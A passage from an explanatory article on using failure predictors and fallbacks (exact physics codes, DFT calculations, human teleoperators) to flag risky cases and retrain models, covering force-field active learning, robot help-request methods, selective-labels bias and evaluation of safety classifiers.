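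Anthropic reported those results itself, and they concern deliberate attacks, mostly in cybersecurity. Users need the detection rate and false-alarm rate on ordinary requests to judge whether the classifiers block too much. Neither those results nor Anthropic's figures showing fewer blocks include these rates.

An outside auditor could estimate both rates by having experts label a random sample of requests and then running the classifier on them. The false-alarm rate would be fairly easy to estimate because harmless requests are plentiful, but the detection rate would be harder because dangerous requests are rare. By the 3/n bound, the auditor would need to test about 300 dangerous requests without a miss to show that the classifier catches at least 99% of such requests. The auditor would probably have to write most of them, and they might not resemble the ones real attackers send.

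## Using predicted failures to improve the system

When a fallback takes over a risky case, its result often shows what the main model should have done. A developer can use that result as training data, which turns the safeguard into a loop:

1. The predictor flags a risky case.
2. The fallback handles it.
3. The system stores the case together with the fallback's result.
4. The developer retrains the main model on the stored cases and on older data.
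5. The developer recalibrates the predictor, because the retrained model fails on different cases.

In a simulation like the one at LLNL, each call to the exact physics code gives the surrogate a new training example with almost no extra computation, because the simulation needed that result anyway. If the surrogate was trained only on temperatures up to 1,000 K and the simulation reaches 1,050 K, retraining on the results of a few calls can extend the surrogate's range to the new temperature. The simulation then needs the physics code again only when conditions change further.

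### Force fields that learn during a simulation

Chemists have tested this loop more thoroughly than anyone else. To simulate how atoms move, a program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, calculates these forces accurately but very slowly. A machine-learned force field predicts them thousands of times faster, but its predictions can be badly wrong for arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data.

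Jinnouchi, Karsai and Kresse (2019), in *On-the-fly machine learning force field generation*, built the loop into the simulation program VASP. At each step, the force field predicts the forces and gives an uncertainty for each. If the largest uncertainty is above a threshold and more than ten steps have passed since the last DFT calculation, the program runs DFT and stores the result. It refits the force field after about five new results, or sooner if the uncertainty reaches twice the threshold.

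The program also updates the threshold while it runs. Just after a refit, the atoms have barely moved since the last DFT calculation, so the uncertainty is about as low as the current force field can achieve. The program records this uncertainty after each refit and sets the threshold to the average of the last ten values, provided they don't vary too much. An alarm therefore means that the uncertainty is higher than it was just after training, not that the error has passed a limit somebody chose.

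In tests on aluminium, silicon, germanium, tin and magnesium oxide, the program skipped more than 99% of the DFT calculations and cut computing time by a factor of more than 200. A typical training simulation of about 33,000 steps therefore needed at most about 330 DFT calculations. The average error was 0.0055 electronvolts per atom for energies and 0.07 electronvolts per ångström for forces.

To find out whether errors of this size mattered, Jinnouchi and colleagues used the force fields to calculate melting points, then corrected them with DFT calculations on 500 to 1,000 structures from the simulations. The correction was below 50 K for 14 of the 17 combinations of material and DFT version they tested, and the largest was 91 K, for silicon. Even after that correction, silicon's calculated melting point was 1,298 K, compared with a measured value of 1,685 K. A model trained on data from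 its fallback, in this case DFT, also reproduces the fallback's errors, and more data from the same fallback won't remove them.

In an experiment on lithium, retraining when the risk score was high worked better than retraining at regular intervals, even though it used far fewer calculations. Shapeev ran the experiment with another colleague, and *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews it. When the program ran DFT only for unfamiliar arrangements, it needed about 50 extra calculations to simulate half a microsecond, and the simulation never broke down. When it ran DFT every 100 steps, it used 1,500 extra calculations, and the simulation still broke down after about 150 trillionths of a second.

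In another test from the same study, loosening the threshold cut the number of DFT calculations from 3,712 to 397 and left the typical force error almost unchanged. But the largest error rose at the loosest setting, which an average would not show.

Some materials need very few exact calculations. *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a similar method, FLARE. According to the review, FLARE needed 39 DFT calculations to learn a force field for silver iodide from a simulation of 48 atoms. That force field then reproduced the sudden increase in silver's movement near 420 K in simulations of 10,976 atoms. Another program, FALCON, ran 500 DFT calculations during the first tenth of a simulation of melting aluminium and only 69 during the rest.

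But the loop can learn only from situations that the simulation reaches. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a test of force fields for 112 materials in which average errors were tiny, but about 9% of the force fields got rare events qualitatively wrong. Some missed a stable defect, and others predicted one that does not exist. About 300 more DFT calculations, chosen with the help of uncertainty estimates, corrected the two examples the researchers examined. Developers can also deliberately push a simulation towards arrangements the model is uncertain about. In one molecule, this produced 90 proton transfers, while an ordinary simulation at the same temperature produced none.

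More recent work starts from large force fields that already cover many materials. Most of these give no uncertainty estimate, so *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025) adds one with Bayesian methods and uses it to decide when to run exact calculations and update the model.

### Robots that ask for help

For a robot, the fallback is often a person who takes over by remote control. The person's movements then become training data. Human time costs far more than computing time, so the robot has to be selective about when it hands over control.

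*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the developer set a budget for how often a robot asks a person for help, such as at 1% of steps. The robot asks when several copies of its control model disagree about what to do, which suggests an unfamiliar situation, or when a separate network estimates that the robot is unlikely to finish the task. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed movements are close to the person's own and the estimated risk of failure is low. After each attempt, the system retrains both the robot and the risk estimator.

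The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that had to thread a ring over a peg.

| Training | Success without help | Success with help | Human actions per training attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 24 of 100 | – | – |
| Person watches and decides when to step in | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 44 |

The robot in the first row received extra demonstrations to make up for the missing corrections, so its low score isn't just due to less data. Corrections at difficult moments helped more than additional demonstrations of the whole task. ThriftyDAgger used twice as many human actions per successful training attempt as the method in which a person watches the robot, but the person watching is busy for the whole attempt.

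That difference matters when one person looks after several robots. Ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks in a session, compared with 5.1 when the volunteers had to watch the robots and decide when to step in. The volunteers also made fewer movements (179 versus 198) and could play a card game between requests.

Later systems use the same loop with more capable robots. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, which predicts what the robot's cameras will show next and asks for human help if the prediction suggests trouble. People have to supervise everything in the first round because there is no predictor yet, but after that they step in only when there is an alarm. Robots and people together succeeded in more than 95% of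 attempts on average.

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) runs several robots at once and queues their requests for help. If a robot has knocked something over, it moves back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene, so the correction starts from a situation the robot could meet again. Yu and colleagues report more than halving the rate of human intervention over several rounds, compared with earlier methods that need constant supervision.

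*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general model that estimates from video how much of a task the robot has completed. The robot asks for help if its progress falls sharply or stalls. With Diff-DAgger, a 2025 method, the robot asks for help when its control model is uncertain about the next movement. The table shows how often a real robot succeeded without help before training and after each of two rounds.

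| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 75%, then 80% | 70%, then 55% | 75%, then 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 30%, then 40% | 25%, then 25% | 35%, then 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 40%, then 45% | 35%, then 50% | 20%, then 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 85%, then 90% | 70%, then 80% | 70%, then 80% |

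Only Reward-DAgger improved in every round on every task. But each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so a difference of five percentage points is a single attempt. Over all four tasks, the robot went from 39 successes in 80 attempts to 51 with Reward-DAgger, 42 with ThriftyDAgger and 44 with Diff-DAgger. The difference between 51 and 44 could easily be due to chance.

To account for human effort, Li and colleagues divide the success rate with help by one plus the share of attempts in which a person takes over. A robot that always succeeds alone scores 1, and one that needs rescuing every time scores at most 0.5. Averaged over the four tasks, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.66 with Reward-DAgger and fell from 0.55 to 0.51 with ThriftyDAgger. The score doesn't include how long each rescue takes. In the tests on the real robot, it also depended on someone judging whether a person could still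 have saved the attempt when the alarm went off.

### False alarms that nobody sees

If the fallback handles every flagged case, nobody learns what the main model would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank that learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan.

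Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and the predictor flags 200 of them.

| | Main model would fail | Main model would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 780 | 800 |

In this table, the predictor caught 80 of 100 failures and raised false alarms in 120 of the 900 cases that would have succeeded, or 13%. The operator can't see these figures, because the fallback handles all 200 flagged cases and the main model's failures are visible only in the other cases, where there are 20. An operator who counts every flag as an avoided failure would conclude that the predictor caught 200 of 220 failures, or 91%, with no false alarms.

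The operator can fix this by picking 50 of the 200 flagged cases at random and running the main model on them as well. Users still get only the fallback's answers, so nobody is at greater risk. On average, the main model will fail on 20 of the 50 and succeed on 30. Each sampled case represents four flagged ones, so the operator multiplies these counts by four to recover the 80 failures and 120 false alarms. For the same reason, the developer should give each sampled case four times the weight of an unflagged one when retraining the predictor.

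If the main model fails on 20 of the 50 sampled cases, the true number of failures among the 200 flagged cases is probably between about 56 and 104. The detection rate would then be between 74% and 84%, and the false-alarm rate between 11% and 16%. Even this rough estimate rules out the operator's original figures.

The sample has to be random. If the operator tests only the flagged cases that look harmless, the predictor will seem to raise more false alarms than it does. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that exact estimates are possible if two conditions hold. Among cases with the same recorded information, whether a case gets a label must not depend on its outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. Random sampling satisfies both.

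Without it, the second condition often fails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if experts always reject a certain kind of case, its outcomes never appear in the data. A model trained on the remaining cases can only extrapolate to the rejected ones.

In a simulation, by contrast, false alarms show up immediately, because the surrogate has already made a prediction to compare with the physics code's result. The hidden errors are among the accepted predictions, for which nobody computed the right answer. The operator should therefore run the physics code on a random sample of those predictions. This sample usually has to be larger, because failures are rarer among accepted predictions. In the example above, 50 checks of unflagged cases would find only one failure on average.

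A robot's alarms are harder to check, because once a person takes over the task, no one can see whether the robot would have failed. In a laboratory, researchers can ignore the alarms and let every attempt finish, as Li and colleagues did in simulation to measure false alarms. A company could ignore a small random share of alarms when the worst outcome is a dropped cup, with someone ready to step in. It shouldn't do this when the robot might injure someone, so for those alarms it would need a simulator or have to accept not knowing the false-alarm rate.

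The missing outcomes can also lead to wrong labels in the training data. When a person steps in, Sirius-Fleet labels the part of the attempt just before that as a failure. If the person was too cautious, the predictor learns to treat a harmless situation as dangerous and asks for help in similar situations later. Liu and colleagues say these labels reflect the risk people perceive rather than the robot's actual chance of failing.

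### Predictors that go out of date

A predictor learns where one version of a model fails. After retraining, the model may handle those cases well and fail on others, so the old predictor would raise false alarms and miss new failures. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) gives an example from a driving simulator, where an uncertainty score with a fixed threshold missed a safety violation and triggered a request for help when the car was driving correctly. The paper argues that fixed thresholds can't adapt to a driving system that is still learning.

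Recalibration needs new data from the current model. ARMADA uses 30 attempts per task in each round. In Reward-DAgger's simulated tests, three rival methods, including SAFE, needed 50 new attempts after every round. The researchers left these methods out of the real-robot tests because calibration with only 20 attempts was too unstable. A developer who retrains every week might spend much of the week recalibrating.

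Reward-DAgger avoids most of this work because it estimates the robot's progress from video and doesn't use the control model's uncertainty or activations. The same settings worked for all eight tasks and in every round. But it raises the alarm later. The robot may fail to grasp an object several times before the system detects the stall, so the method is closer to failure detection than to prediction, and Li and colleagues say it is less suitable for high-risk work.

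The predictor's risk score shouldn't be part of the model's training target, because training the model to lower that score may make the fault harder to detect without fixing it.

### Getting worse at everything else

Flagged cases are unusual by design, so a model trained only on them can become worse at handling ordinary ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a study in which researchers further trained a general force field on gold surfaces. It became much more accurate for gold, but its energy error on the original materials rose from 11 to 302 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The gold data were not flagged cases, but they were similarly narrow.

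Mixing old data into the training limits how much the error on that data rises. When the researchers trained on gold and the original materials together, with a separate output layer for each, the error on the original materials rose only to 27. This took about 100 times as long, and the error for gold was 2.8 instead of 1.0. Reward-DAgger uses a simpler mixture of 30% original demonstrations and 70% corrections in its simulated tests.

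Even without forgetting, a selection rule can pick cases that rarely occur in use. A method that looked for varied arrangements of carbon atoms collected too many distorted ones, and its developers had to replace a fifth of the data with ordinary arrangements. The review also mentions a case in which random sampling produced a better force field than selection by uncertainty. Developers should therefore also compare their selected training set with a randomly chosen one of the same size.

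### Measuring improvement

As with Anthropic's biology classifier, fewer flags could mean either that the system has improved or that it now misses more failures, so how often the system uses its fallback doesn't show by itself whether the loop is working. To find out, a developer can run each version on the same test set, first with the main model alone and then with the predictor and fallback switched on.

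Here are two possible results of a round of retraining, on an invented test set of 1,000 cases.

| Version | Failures of the main model alone | Uses of the fallback | Failures with the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 200 | 20 |
| Result A | 60 | 120 | 12 |
| Result B | 100 | 120 | 45 |

Fallback use falls by 40% in both result A and result B. In A, the main model has improved and the whole system fails less often, while in B the main model is no better and the alarm misses more failures.

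The test cases should be a random sample of real use, and they must stay out of training and calibration. The stored fallback results can't serve as the test set, because they contain only cases an earlier predictor flagged. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in AI systems meant to improve human decisions, where the available data come from the decision process the developers want to change. If the tasks change over time, the developer should add a second test set and keep the old one, so that results remain comparable and any forgetting can be detected.

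Known rare failures need their own tests, because an overall average can hide them. Chepkasov and colleagues describe force fields for a battery electrolyte that wrongly made lithium ions pair up. Removing the fault took several more rounds of learning after the initial training had seemed sufficient.

The test set also has to be large enough to detect the expected improvement. In the block-stacking task, Reward-DAgger's rise from 65% to 80% meant three more successes in 20 attempts. The researchers would need about 140 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Starting both versions from the same set of positions can reduce that number, because some of the variation between attempts then cancels out.
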